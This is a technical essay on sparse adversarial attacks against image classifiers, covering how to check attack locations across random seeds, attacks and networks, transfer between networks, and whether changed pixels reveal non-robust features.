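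In a successful attack on ResNet, the difference began as a small spot and grew until it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's map, so one pixel can influence a large part of a deep network. This spread is weak evidence for the receptive-field account, because every convolutional layer spreads a local change over a wider area, whether or not the change is harmful.

One failed change had almost vanished by the last layer. Another spread at least as strongly as the successful one but only lowered the network's confidence from 99% to 52%. A third also spread strongly but only lowered the confidence from 100% to 99%. When Vargas and Su averaged the differences in each layer separately for all successes and all failures, the two curves were too similar to tell apart.

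Propagation maps miss the distinction because they measure how much the feature maps change and ignore which class the change favours. In a network whose class scores are weighted sums of the last feature maps, a small addition fixes this. If c is the correct class and r the rival, the margin changes by

Δm = Σ_k (w_c,k − w_r,k) · mean(F_k^adv − F_k)

where w_c,k is the weight of feature map k for class c, and the mean runs over all cells of the map. Suppose one feature map rises by 2 on average and the others stay the same. If its weight for the correct class is 1 lower than for the rival, the margin falls by 2. If the weight is 1 higher, the margin rises by 2. The propagation map looks the same in both cases.

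### Running the same attack with new seeds

Many sparse attacks start from random pixels or random colours, so a second run can return a different support for the same picture and network. The additive model in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* shows how different two equally good supports can be. Its margin is

m(S) = m₀ − a · |S ∩ H|

where S is the support, H is the set of helpful pixels and a is the amount by which each of them lowers the margin. In the paper's example, 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful, and the attack may change 20 and needs 10 helpful ones.

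Any 10 of the 50 helpful pixels will do, which gives about 10.3 billion different minimal supports. A search that swaps one random pixel at a time has no reason to prefer any of them. Once the analyst has removed the idle pixels, two runs will share on average

10 × 10 / 50 = 2 pixels

The two supports have no pixel in common in about 8% of pairs, and they share at least half their pixels in fewer than 2%. If the analyst leaves in the 10 idle pixels, each support has 20 pixels, and the two still share only about 2.1.

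Every pixel in the cleaned supports is helpful in this model, so the attack's positions are not mostly chance, even though the two maps share only 2 of their 10 pixels. Overlap between runs, like overlap with an object, needs to be compared with a baseline. Two sets of 10 pixels drawn at random from the whole picture would share only 0.1 on average, so an overlap of 2 is about 20 times the chance level.

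The overlap can also give a rough count of the helpful pixels. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, then checking how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Here the two runs are the two catches, and dividing the product of their support sizes by the average overlap gives an estimate of 10 × 10 / 2 = 50 pixels. In a real network some pixels help more than others, and the strongest ones will keep appearing in different runs, which raises the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

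Each helpful pixel has a 20% chance of appearing in any one support, so five runs find about 67% of the helpful pixels, ten find 89% and twenty find 99%. A map of how often each pixel appears is therefore much more informative than the support from one run. Over twenty runs without any cleaning, a helpful pixel appears four times on average and an unhelpful one 0.2 times.

The share of changed pixels in each region varies less between runs than the choice of individual pixels. If 30 of the 50 helpful pixels lie on the object, a cleaned support of 10 pixels has 6 there on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4, or 14 percentage points. That is a wide spread for one picture, but averaging over 200 pictures reduces the error due to the seeds to about 1 point. A study can therefore report a reliable share for the object even when no two runs change the same set of pixels.

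To test how well the model describes real networks, the paper compared the effect of swapping one pixel for another with the sum of the separate effects of adding the new pixel and dropping the old one. The correlation was between 0.95 and 1.00 on all 17 networks. This supports additivity for single swaps partway through a search, but it does not show that all helpful pixels are equally strong or that the effects of larger groups of changes add up.

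Similar success rates across runs do not show that an attack changed the same pixels each time. In the additive model, every run succeeds but the supports mostly differ. Over three seeds, GRS failed on 7.7%, 7.6% and 8.5% of pictures on one attack-resistant ResNet-50 for ImageNet, but the paper does not compare the supports from those runs. The seed can also affect which pictures the attack fails on. On one attack-resistant CIFAR-10 network, an earlier version of GRS left 4.3% of pictures unbroken after one run and 3.3% after two, counting a success in either run.

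Some attacks, such as SparseFool, make no random choices, so they return the same support every time they start from the same picture with the same settings. These repeated runs don't show whether other supports would work. Before each run, an analyst can add noise that is too weak to change the label by itself, and then compare the resulting supports.

### Changing the attack

If the positions agree across seeds, they may still reflect a preference built into the attack. The next check is to run a different attack on the same network and pictures, ideally one that selects pixels by a different rule. Agreement between Sparse-RS, which uses no gradients, and sparse-PGD is stronger evidence about the network than agreement between two attacks that follow the same gradient. All attacks are limited to the same valid range of pixel values, so the comparison still needs a baseline that accounts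 for how far each pixel can change.

Two attacks can be compared only on pictures that both break, which can shrink the sample severely. Zhong and Liu trained a CIFAR-10 network on sparse attacks with a method called sTRADES. The network classified 89.8% of the clean test pictures correctly. With 20 pixels, Sparse-RS reduced its accuracy to 61.8%, while one version of sparse-PGD reduced it only to 84.6%. Sparse-RS therefore broke 28.0% of the test pictures and sparse-PGD broke 5.2%. A comparison of their successful supports could cover at most 5.2% of the test set, and those pictures are probably unusually easy to attack.

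Published figures are often unsuitable for this check because researchers choose them to show which attack is stronger. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* shows the pixels that three attacks changed in six ImageNet pictures, using the same attack-resistant network. GRS succeeded on all six, while sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS failed on all six. Sparse-RS returns the clean picture when it fails, so its row shows no changed pixels. The figure therefore cannot show whether the three attacks change pixels in similar places when they succeed.

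If attacks with different selection rules place similar shares of their pixels on the object, after accounting for how much each pixel can change, the preference probably comes from the network and the images. If the shares differ, at least one attack is biasing the locations, and a claim about the network should not rest on either attack alone. The attacks need not choose the same individual pixels, since even two runs of one attack may have only a few in common.

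### Changing the network

The last check is to run the same attack on the same pictures with a different network. It matters most for claims that a training method changed what a network is sensitive to.

Zhong and Liu ran sparse attacks on two ResNet-34 networks for ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. One network was trained normally and the other was adversarially trained on sparse-PGD. They report that the attacks on the second network changed mostly foreground pixels, which they say fits the intuition that the foreground holds most of a picture's meaning.

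They judged this by eye, from four pictures for the trained network and four different ones for the ordinary network, so any difference could come from the pictures rather than the networks. A turtle that fills the frame will contain more changed pixels than a small bird, whichever network the attack targets.

The training also changes which pictures an attack can get the network to misclassify. Zhong and Liu tested 500 pictures, allowing the attack to change up to 200 pixels in each. The ordinary network classified 415 correctly, and one version of sparse-PGD made it misclassify 414 of those. The sparse-trained network classified 431 correctly, and the same attack made it misclassify only 41. The successful examples for the second network therefore come from a small and unusual group of pictures.

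The four published examples suggest how this group might differ. On the sparse-trained network, the attack changed the label from mud turtle to box turtle, from quail to partridge, and from black and gold garden spider to garden spider. The fourth change, from alligator lizard to water snake, was less close. The examples for the ordinary network include a triceratops labelled as a spotted salamander and a frilled lizard labelled as a hornbill. If only pictures with a very similar rival class remain breakable after training, the attack may have to alter details of the animal itself, which would put its pixels on the foreground. Eight pictures are too few to test this explanation.

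An attack may need to change more pixels to fool a more resistant network, so comparisons between networks also need to control for the number of changed pixels. When Modas and colleagues ran SparseFool on CIFAR-10 networks, adversarial training raised the typical number of changed pixels from about 13 (1.27% of the image) to about 25 (2.44%). The extra pixels may be weaker ones that the attack would not have needed on the original network. Comparing only the 13 strongest pixels in each set would show whether the main positions moved.

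A proper test of the foreground shift would attack the same pictures on both networks, keep the pictures that both misclassify after the attack, and compare the share of changed pixels inside an object mask. It would also include a second version of each network, trained the same way from a different random start. If two ordinary networks differ from each other as much as they differ from the sparse-trained one, the shift is not evidence about sparse training. Such differences can be large. Carter and colleagues found that pixel subsets from one ResNet18 did not work on another.

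### Combining attacks and networks in one table

Changing only the attack or only the network leaves open whether the result would hold for other combinations. A two-way design runs every attack on every network with the same pictures. The numbers below are invented. They give the share of changed pixels that fall on the object, which covers 30% of each picture:

| | Ordinary network | Sparse-trained network | Average |
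|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | 36% | 54% | 45% |
| Sparse-PGD | 48% | 66% | 57% |
| Average | 42% | 60% | 51% |

With either attack, the object's share is 18 percentage points higher on the sparse-trained network than on the ordinary one, which is the network effect. The attack effect is 12 points, the increase from Sparse-RS to sparse-PGD on either network. Someone who compared Sparse-RS on the ordinary network with sparse-PGD on the sparse-trained one would find a 30-point increase and might wrongly attribute all of it to training.

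The two effects may not simply add up. Suppose Sparse-RS had stayed at 36% on the sparse-trained network and the other three numbers were the same. Training would then shift the positions by 18 points for sparse-PGD and by nothing for Sparse-RS, which statisticians call an interaction. This would suggest that training changed the gradients sparse-PGD follows without much changing where pixels are vulnerable. That is realistic because gradients can be misleading on networks with sparse training. CornerSearch initially tests every pixel, which would show directly whether the vulnerable pixels had moved.

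Each cell should contain several seeds, and each column several separately trained networks. With only one network per column, the 18 points describe only those two networks, rather than two kinds of training. Uncertainty estimates should again treat the picture as the unit and keep all its results together, because an unusual picture affects every cell.

The four cells should contain the same pictures. If this leaves too few pictures, a larger budget will let more attacks succeed, but it also lets them succeed with less carefully chosen pixels. The analyst can instead include failed attempts. The analyst should ideally report results with and without the failures, since a pattern that appears only among the successes may come from the choice of pictures.

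### Transfer between networks

A quicker comparison takes a picture that fools one network and shows it to another. If it fools both, the attack transfers. Modas and colleagues did this in 2018 with SparseFool on 4,000 ImageNet photographs. They report the transfer rates separately from those of their random control, which matched the typical size of SparseFool's support on each network, but the two are more informative together:

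| Network shown the picture | Random changes | SparseFool changes made for another network |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 18.2% | 25.3% (from ResNet-101), 28.2% (from DenseNet-161) |
| ResNet-101 | 13.2% | 10.8% (from VGG-16), 17.5% (from DenseNet-161) |
| DenseNet-161 | 14.5% | 8.2% (from VGG-16), 12.1% (from ResNet-101) |

On a fourth network, Inception-v3, the random changes fooled 9.6% of pictures, and the transfer test did not include it.

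Three of the six transfer rates are below the random control for the same network. Modas and colleagues take the transfer as a sign that different architectures share some "semantic information", but add that the changes mostly depend on the network. The random control weakens the claim about shared information. On DenseNet-161, changes that SparseFool chose for another network were less effective than random ones.

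The random control does not perfectly match the SparseFool changes, however. SparseFool changed about 0.18% of the pixels on VGG-16 and 0.29% on DenseNet-161, or roughly 90 and 146 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. The changes made for VGG-16 therefore covered fewer pixels than the random changes on DenseNet-161. The control also used only extreme values, and it chose positions separately in each colour channel, which may have spread the random changes over more pixels.

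Lin and colleagues reported much higher transfer rates in 2025. Changes made to fool VGG-19 also fooled VGG-16 on 99.1% of pictures, ResNet-101 on 63.3% and ResNet-152 on 55.1%. Changes made to fool ResNet-101 fooled the other three networks on 86.3% to 89.9% of pictures. The high rate between VGG-19 and VGG-16 is unsurprising because their architectures are similar, but that similarity cannot explain the whole gap between the two studies. Both studies tested changes made for ResNet-101 on VGG-16, and the rates were 25.3% for SparseFool and 87.6% for Lin and colleagues' attack.

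One possible cause is that the studies counted pictures differently. The VGG-16 that Modas and colleagues used labelled 71.59% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, so a study that counts every wrong label as a success would start at about 28% before changing a pixel. Modas and colleagues define success as a change in the network's prediction, so their rate includes pictures that the network already got wrong only if the attack moved them to another label. Their rate of 8.2% on DenseNet-161 confirms that they did not count every wrong label, because that network was wrong on 22.35% of clean pictures.

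Lin and colleagues state no rule for excluding pictures that a network already misclassified, but they probably did not count all of them as successes. In their table, GreedyFool, an older sparse attack, has a success rate of only 8.2% when the changes it made for VGG-19 are tested on ResNet-101. The ResNet-101 in the SparseFool study was wrong on 22.63% of clean pictures. If theirs made about as many mistakes, counting them all as successes would have put the rate well above 8.2%.

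Counting pictures that the network already misclassified could not close the gap either. Even if Lin and colleagues' rate of 63.3% on ResNet-101 included the 22.63% of pictures misclassified before the attack, the attack would still have fooled the network on (63.3 − 22.63) / 77.37, or 53%, of the pictures it first got right. The same correction lowers the 87.6% on VGG-16 to 83%.

The attacks differ in a way that should affect transfer. SparseFool stops as soon as the first network's label changes, so its pictures often lie just past the decision boundary, and a second network with a slightly different boundary may still classify them correctly. Lin and colleagues start from a dense attack, which changes nearly every pixel slightly, and then remove changes while continuing to optimise a loss that favours the wrong label. In one of their examples, a change made for VGG-16 led VGG-19 to choose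 the wrong label "mink" with 97.9% confidence. Lin and colleagues do not state how many pixels each attack could change in the transfer test.

Other rows of their table suggest that some of the transfer depends little on which pixels the attack chose. The changes that FMN, another older attack, made for ResNet-101 fooled that network on 60.1% of pictures and VGG-16 on 82.6%. An attack should do best on the network that guided it, so when it does better on another, the second network may be fragile to almost any change of that size. Zhong and Liu found a smaller gap on CIFAR-10, where 20-pixel Sparse-RS changes made for a ResNet-18 fooled it on 33.0% of pictures and a VGG-11 on 37.4%. Neither study includes a random-pixel control in its transfer test, so their results don't show how much of the transfer depends on where the pixels are.

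Transfer also tests positions and values together. An attack would not transfer between two networks that are vulnerable at the same mid-grey pixel if one misclassifies the picture when the pixel turns white and the other when it turns black. To compare positions alone, an analyst can keep the support from the first network and search for new values on the second, using random supports of equal size and supports from other pictures as controls. The budget should be barely large enough for the attack to succeed. If the first network's support clearly outperforms both controls, the two networks share vulnerable positions in that picture. If it outperforms only the random supports, they may share no more than a tendency to be vulnerable near the centre.

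## Whether the locations expose non-robust features

Two networks may share vulnerable positions because they learned the same patterns from their training pictures. Some patterns, called non-robust features, predict the label well on ordinary pictures but are easy for an attacker to reverse. The idea comes from work on dense attacks. Applying it to sparse attacks, and treating the changed pixels as the locations of such features, requires several further assumptions.

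### Useful, robustly useful and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, such as how furry it is. They consider two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and scale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it correlates with the label:

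E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

Here E is the average over pictures and their labels. A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if it remains useful after the worst change an attacker may make:

E[inf_{δ∈Δ(x)} y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary pictures, but its average correlation with the label can become negative when each picture x is altered by a change from Δ(x), the set of changes allowed for x.

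"Robust" therefore has no meaning until someone specifies Δ. Suppose a greyscale picture has 1,024 pixels and two useful features. The first is a spot, a single pixel with brightness 0.8 in one class and 0.2 in the other. The second is a faint chequerboard over the remaining mid-grey pixels, whose squares are alternately 0.01 lighter and darker than mid-grey, with the pattern reversed in the other class. The table gives each feature's agreement with the label, y · f(x), before scaling:

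| Feature | Clean picture | Every pixel may change by 0.03 | Any 10 pixels may take any value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot (brightness minus 0.5) | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.50 |
| Chequerboard (average over its pixels) | 0.010 | −0.020 | 0.005 |

The spot is robust to the dense change but not to the sparse one, and the chequerboard is the opposite.

### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial changes contain useful features by training a network on pictures with the wrong labels:

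1. Train an ordinary network, a ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for every training picture, either at random or by always taking the next class in the list.
3. Attack the picture with 100 steps of projected gradient descent towards the target, keeping the L2 length of the change to at most 0.5.
4. Label the attacked picture with the target class.
5. Train a new network on these pictures and labels in the ordinary way.
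6. Test the new network on unaltered test pictures with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training pictures look like the originals with wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment on a version of ImageNet with nine broad animal classes:

| Training data | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
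| Attacked pictures, next-class targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The new network could not have learned the correct labels from the visible objects, so the changes must have contained patterns that also predict the class on ordinary pictures.

The next-class version is the stricter test. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains that random targets leave robust features uncorrelated with the new labels, and the attack can then create a small correlation that a network can learn from. With next-class targets, robust features are consistently paired with the wrong label. A network that learned them would label each test picture as the next class, but the new network did so only 16.2% of the time. When Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to make the changes instead, the new network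 labeled 5.8% of test pictures correctly and gave 65.5% the next-class label.

Others have reproduced the effect, but its size varies. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) obtained 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with next-class targets. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) used next-class targets and obtained 33.2% with a larger L2 limit and 23.7% with an L∞ limit. In the L∞ run, the network gave the next-class label more often (40.4%) than the correct one, so whether a network relies more on non-robust features or on visible objects depends on the attack.

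*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, a comment by Eric Wallace in the same 2019 discussion, suggests instead that the new network is copying the old one through its labels. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new network cannot be copying weights. It could be copying features, but that is what they hypothesize, and copied features would help on clean pictures only if they were useful.

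### From changed pixels to non-robust features

*Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* goes from locations to features. It takes the way SparseFool's changes gather around heads, and sometimes resemble the wrong class, as a hint that attacks reflect the features networks use, and connects this to research on non-robust features. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

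1. The changed pixels caused the error.
2. They did so by reversing or imitating a feature that the network uses.
3. That feature predicts the label on ordinary pictures.
4. The allowed changes can reverse it across the dataset, not just in one picture.
5. The feature is located at the changed pixels.

Restoring the changed pixels one at a time or in groups can show that they caused the error. Testing whether they caused it through a feature requires a hypothesis about what that feature is. If the attack added "leading noise", the pixels' positions do not show where the clean image had a feature of its own class.

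The locations support premise 3 least. A sparse attack can succeed even if the changed pixels have nothing to do with a predictive pattern. Shamir and colleagues prove that the geometry of a network's decision boundaries can be enough to produce sparse adversarial changes. Ilyas and colleagues object that the proof does not account for how much each pixel must change or whether its new value is valid, so it cannot distinguish fragile networks from moderately robust ones. Even so, the proof shows how sparse attacks could arise without involving useful features.

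Premise 4 is almost automatically true for sparse attacks. If planes usually appear against blue sky, the blueness of the top left pixel is a useful feature, and changing that one pixel can reverse it. The same holds for every pixel whose value correlates at all with the label. In this weak sense, nearly every position in a picture has a non-robust feature, whether or not an attack changes it. The argument therefore depends on showing that the network uses the feature.

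Nakkiran makes a related objection, calling the definition vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all real data. Suppose a corner pixel is black in every real picture. Adding 100 times its brightness to a robust feature changes nothing on real pictures, but whitening the corner makes the sum large and positive for both classes. The sum counts as useful and non-robust, although the corner carries no information about the label. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) also builds such features by combining a useful robust part with a useless fragile one. Engstrom and colleagues accept that their definition allows these features, but point out that such features could not explain the relabelling result. An attack on one would alter only the useless part, so a network trained on the attacked pictures would learn nothing that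 helps on clean ones.

### A location is not a feature

The main gap in the argument is premise 5, because a feature may depend on many pixels at once. Suppose a network uses the brightness of pixel 1 minus that of pixel 2, and the two pixels are 0.6 and 0.4. Blackening pixel 1 or whitening pixel 2 changes this feature from 0.2 to −0.4, so attacks at different locations can reverse the sign of the same feature. If the network also uses the sum of pixels 1 and 3, an attack on pixel 1 changes both features, and its location does not show which feature mattered.

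Chattopadhyay and colleagues tried to apply the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues, which describe functions, to individual pixels. They place a pixel in the region of importance if its correlation with the correct label exceeds a threshold. This test can miss a feature completely. Suppose two pixels are each black or white with equal probability, and the label depends only on whether they match. Neither pixel correlates with the label by itself, but together they predict it perfectly, and changing either one reverses the prediction.

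A feature also applies across a whole dataset, not just to the one picture in which a pixel is changed. A feature that detects dogs' ears has no fixed coordinates, because an ear can appear anywhere in a picture. Networks can also learn different features from the same data. Crawford and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on a version of CIFAR-10 built to contain only the features of an adversarially trained network. Under an L∞ attack of 8/255, the new network's accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained one. They found that non-robust features had returned, and concluded that features depend on how a network processes its input as well as on the data.

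The pixels an attack changes are a good source of hypotheses about which features it exploits. To test a hypothesis, an analyst should write the feature as a function of the image, such as the contrast between the eyes and the surrounding fur. They can then measure how well the feature predicts the label on new clean pictures, and whether the attack reverses it more than equally large changes elsewhere in the picture do.

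### The relabelling experiment with sparse changes

The relabelling experiments by Ilyas, Nakkiran, Crawford and their colleagues used projected gradient descent, a dense attack, so their results do not cover sparse changes. Ilyas and colleagues also limited the total change to each image to an L2 length of 0.5, which would rule out most sparse attacks. Turning a single black pixel white in all three colours has an L2 length of √3, or about 1.73.

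A sparse version would use a targeted attack with next-class targets and a limit of perhaps 20 pixels on CIFAR-10. The researcher would remove idle pixels, give each attacked picture its target label, train a new network on these pictures and test it on clean ones. A dense attack on the same pictures would provide a comparison. The researcher would also need to check that the attacked pictures still show the original class, because 20 pixels can redraw part of a small picture.

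Bright dots are easy to detect, so a network trained on sparse changes might learn that a red dot near the top means "cat". That rule could fit the training pictures perfectly but be useless on clean ones, which have no dots, so the network could fail the test even if the dots also contained useful features. The original experiment largely avoided this problem. Adding random decoy dots to every training picture would make such rules less reliable, as long as the decoys do not change the attacked network's prediction.

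| Result on clean test pictures | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Correct labels well above 10% | The sparse changes contain patterns that predict the class on ordinary pictures |
| Mostly next-class labels | The new network learned the visible objects, and the changes taught it little |
| Near chance for both sets of labels | The new network may have learned the dots as a code, so the test is inconclusive |

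Even the first result would not show that positions matter, because the colours might carry the information. A researcher could test this by moving each set of changes to positions taken from another picture with the same target, then repeating the training. If accuracy on clean pictures stays the same, the changes' exact positions relative to the picture's content were unimportant, but if it falls to chance, the useful patterns depend on those positions.

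### Adversarial examples that carry no useful feature

Nakkiran showed that dense attacks can succeed without useful features. The method attacks one ResNet18 while using ten others, trained from different random starts, as a check. Each step moves the picture towards the target class for the attacked network and towards the correct class for the other ten. This favours weaknesses peculiar to the attacked network. The table gives the L2 results, with transfer measured on a newly trained network and the same target class:

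| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the attacked network | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Transfer to a new network | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Relabelling test, correct labels | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| Relabelling test, next-class labels | 27.3% | 70.8% |

Both attacks almost always succeed, but a network trained on the pictures from Nakkiran's attack learns the visible objects instead of any hidden pattern. Crawford and colleagues confirmed this failure, obtaining 7.8% with next-class targets and 11.3% with random ones. Engstrom and colleagues accept the result, saying they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features. They see the low transfer as further evidence that transfer and useful features are linked.

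Nakkiran's other example, "adversarial squares", is harder to apply to sparse attacks. Each image is all black or all white with slight noise, and 10% of the images have the wrong label. Tiny dense changes made an overfitted ResNet18 misclassify almost all of them, although a simple linear classifier could resist changes 90 times as large. Nakkiran argues that this dataset has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. For one-pixel changes, however, each pixel's brightness is a non-robust feature, because it predicts the label 90% of the time and an attacker can reverse it.

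Crawford and colleagues measure this distinction. They run the clean and attacked pictures through four other networks trained in the same way as the attacked network, then divide the shift in the four networks' average output by the typical distance between clean pictures of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the other networks also classify the attacked picture differently, while a score near 0 indicates what the paper calls an adversarial bug, a weakness of one network. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 39.6% of successful L∞ attacks scored below 0.10 when each value could change by up to 3/255, but only 0.2% did at 8/255.

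If sparse attacks behave similarly, an attack that stops as soon as the label changes may find more bugs than one that continues past that point. The score would suit sparse attacks, but a flaw that the networks share can score like a useful feature. For example, retraining the breast-tissue network would probably reproduce its weakness at even coordinates, so the comparison networks should include other architectures.

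Crawford and colleagues also altered attacked pictures with the random flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts used in training. Pictures from an ordinary attack kept the target label 95.1% of the time, while those from Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time and usually returned to the correct class. An analyst can run the same check on a sparse attack. Cropping moves the picture and the changed pixels together, so this check differs from moving a successful change to a neighbouring pixel.

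### Features that are useful only with labels

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are useful outside supervised learning, which trains a network on labelled pictures. Like Ilyas and colleagues, they made one dataset from the features of an ordinary network and another from those of an adversarially trained network. They trained networks on each dataset, either with labels or with one of three methods that do not use them: matching altered copies of a picture, filling in hidden patches and removing noise. To score what each network had learned, they trained a linear classifier on the network's internal features and divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy obtained with normal pictures.

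On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four training methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On the larger Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust features scored 0.645 with supervised learning but only 0.141 with noise removal. Li and colleagues also found that attacks made for one training method hardly transfer to networks trained by another. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for a particular training method, not real features of the pictures.

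This does not contradict the relabelling result, since a pattern that helps only supervised classifiers is still useful by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues. The non-robust features also came from supervised networks, which gives supervised learning an advantage in the comparison. But the finding affects how to interpret locations, because a pattern that a classifier relies on at some position may still reveal little about the object. For example, a watermark found only on pictures of horses would help a classifier without being part of a horse.

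### Interference between features

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trace attacks to the way networks store features. A feature can correspond to a direction in the space of a network's internal values. A network can store more features than this space has dimensions, which is called superposition, but the directions then cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Networks can suppress small amounts of this interference, but an attacker can make many small amounts add up. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 raises the target by 0.5.

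Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition, where a network stores more features than it has units, makes models more vulnerable to attack. In toy models that store up to 100 features in 20 hidden units, those with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, they could only estimate superposition indirectly, using a second network that breaks the internal values into separate features. This worked better on adversarially trained networks, which suggests that they have less superposition. In the last stage of the network, projected gradient descent raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, but a simpler one-step attack raised it only to 128. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not control superposition in the real networks, so they cannot tell how much of the vulnerability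 it causes.

One suggested explanation for the relabelling result is that attacks contain interfering combinations of useful circuits. If so, the changed pixels might activate many features unrelated to the original or the target class, and their positions would not show where the target feature normally appears. To test this for sparse attacks, an analyst could count the active features before and after the attack. Extreme pixels may activate extra features even when they don't change the label, so the analyst should also count features in control images, with equally extreme pixels placed where they leave the label correct.

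### What each account predicts for sparse attacks

None of these accounts was written to explain sparse attacks, so the following predictions are extrapolations:

| Account | Where sparse changes should fall | Whether they should transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Useful non-robust features | Where a few pixels can reverse or imitate a predictive pattern, in similar regions across networks | Often, between networks that learned the same patterns |
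| Bugs in one network | In regions that vary between training runs | Rarely, even to the same architecture |
| Shortcuts of one training method | In similar regions for networks trained by the same method, but not necessarily for others | Often within a training method, rarely between methods |
| Superposition | Where a few pixels activate many interfering features, on or off the object | More often between networks that store their features in similar ways |

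The evidence on sparse attacks does not settle whether their locations expose non-robust features. SparseFool's changes often transferred no better than random ones, which fits the bug account. Lin and colleagues reported much higher transfer rates, which fit the feature account, but they did not include a random control. The reported shift towards the foreground after sparse training would also fit the feature account, but it is based on eight pictures.

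Retraining the attacked network from several random starts would be more informative. If bugs explain the locations, the attack should change different regions each time, while the other three accounts allow similar regions to recur. The comparison should use each region's share of the changes rather than individual pixels. Adding networks trained without labels would then test the shortcut account.

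### Whether sparse and dense attacks use different features

Modas's 2022 thesis, *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, infers from a robustness test that sparse and dense attacks exploit different image features. Modas trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against L∞ attacks of 8/255, then attacked it with SparseFool. The attack still succeeded on every picture and changed only about twice as many pixels as it did on the ordinary network. The thesis calls the effects of sparse and L∞ changes on robustness "mutually exclusive", in a loose sense.

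The success rate is weak evidence, because SparseFool has no fixed limit on the number of pixels and keeps going until the label changes. The pixel count is more informative, and its rise shows that L∞ training gave some protection against sparse changes. That protection may be greater than the pixel counts indicate. On the ordinary network, SparseFool changed far more pixels than necessary, with a median of about 13, while the one-pixel attack, allowed to add pixels until it succeeded, needed a median of only 0.2%, or about 2 pixels, in a test on 100 pictures. SparseFool took less than half as long on the adversarially trained network, which the thesis attributes to flatter decision boundaries that suit the attack's approximation. If it also changed fewer unnecessary pixels there, the true increase was more than twofold.

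Even if a classifier resisted every dense attack and no sparse ones, that would not show that the two kinds of attack use different features. Suppose a classifier has only one feature, the total brightness of ten pixels, and its margin is that total minus 5. If each pixel is 0.6, the margin is 1. Darkening every pixel by 8/255 lowers the margin to 0.69, so the label stays correct. Blackening two pixels lowers it to −0.2, so the label becomes wrong, although both attacks act on the same feature.

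The thesis's inference could still be right. A network that used both the spot and the chequerboard could learn from L∞ training to ignore the chequerboard but remain vulnerable at the spot. The relabelling experiment could test this on Modas's adversarially trained network. It would use next-class targets and two sets of attacked pictures, one with dense changes of up to 8/255 and one with sparse changes. If a new network learned to classify clean pictures well only from the sparse set, the adversarially trained network would contain useful features that sparse changes can reverse but dense changes of that size cannot. If the new network learned equally well from both sets, the attacks might be using the same features, and the inference would need other evidence.
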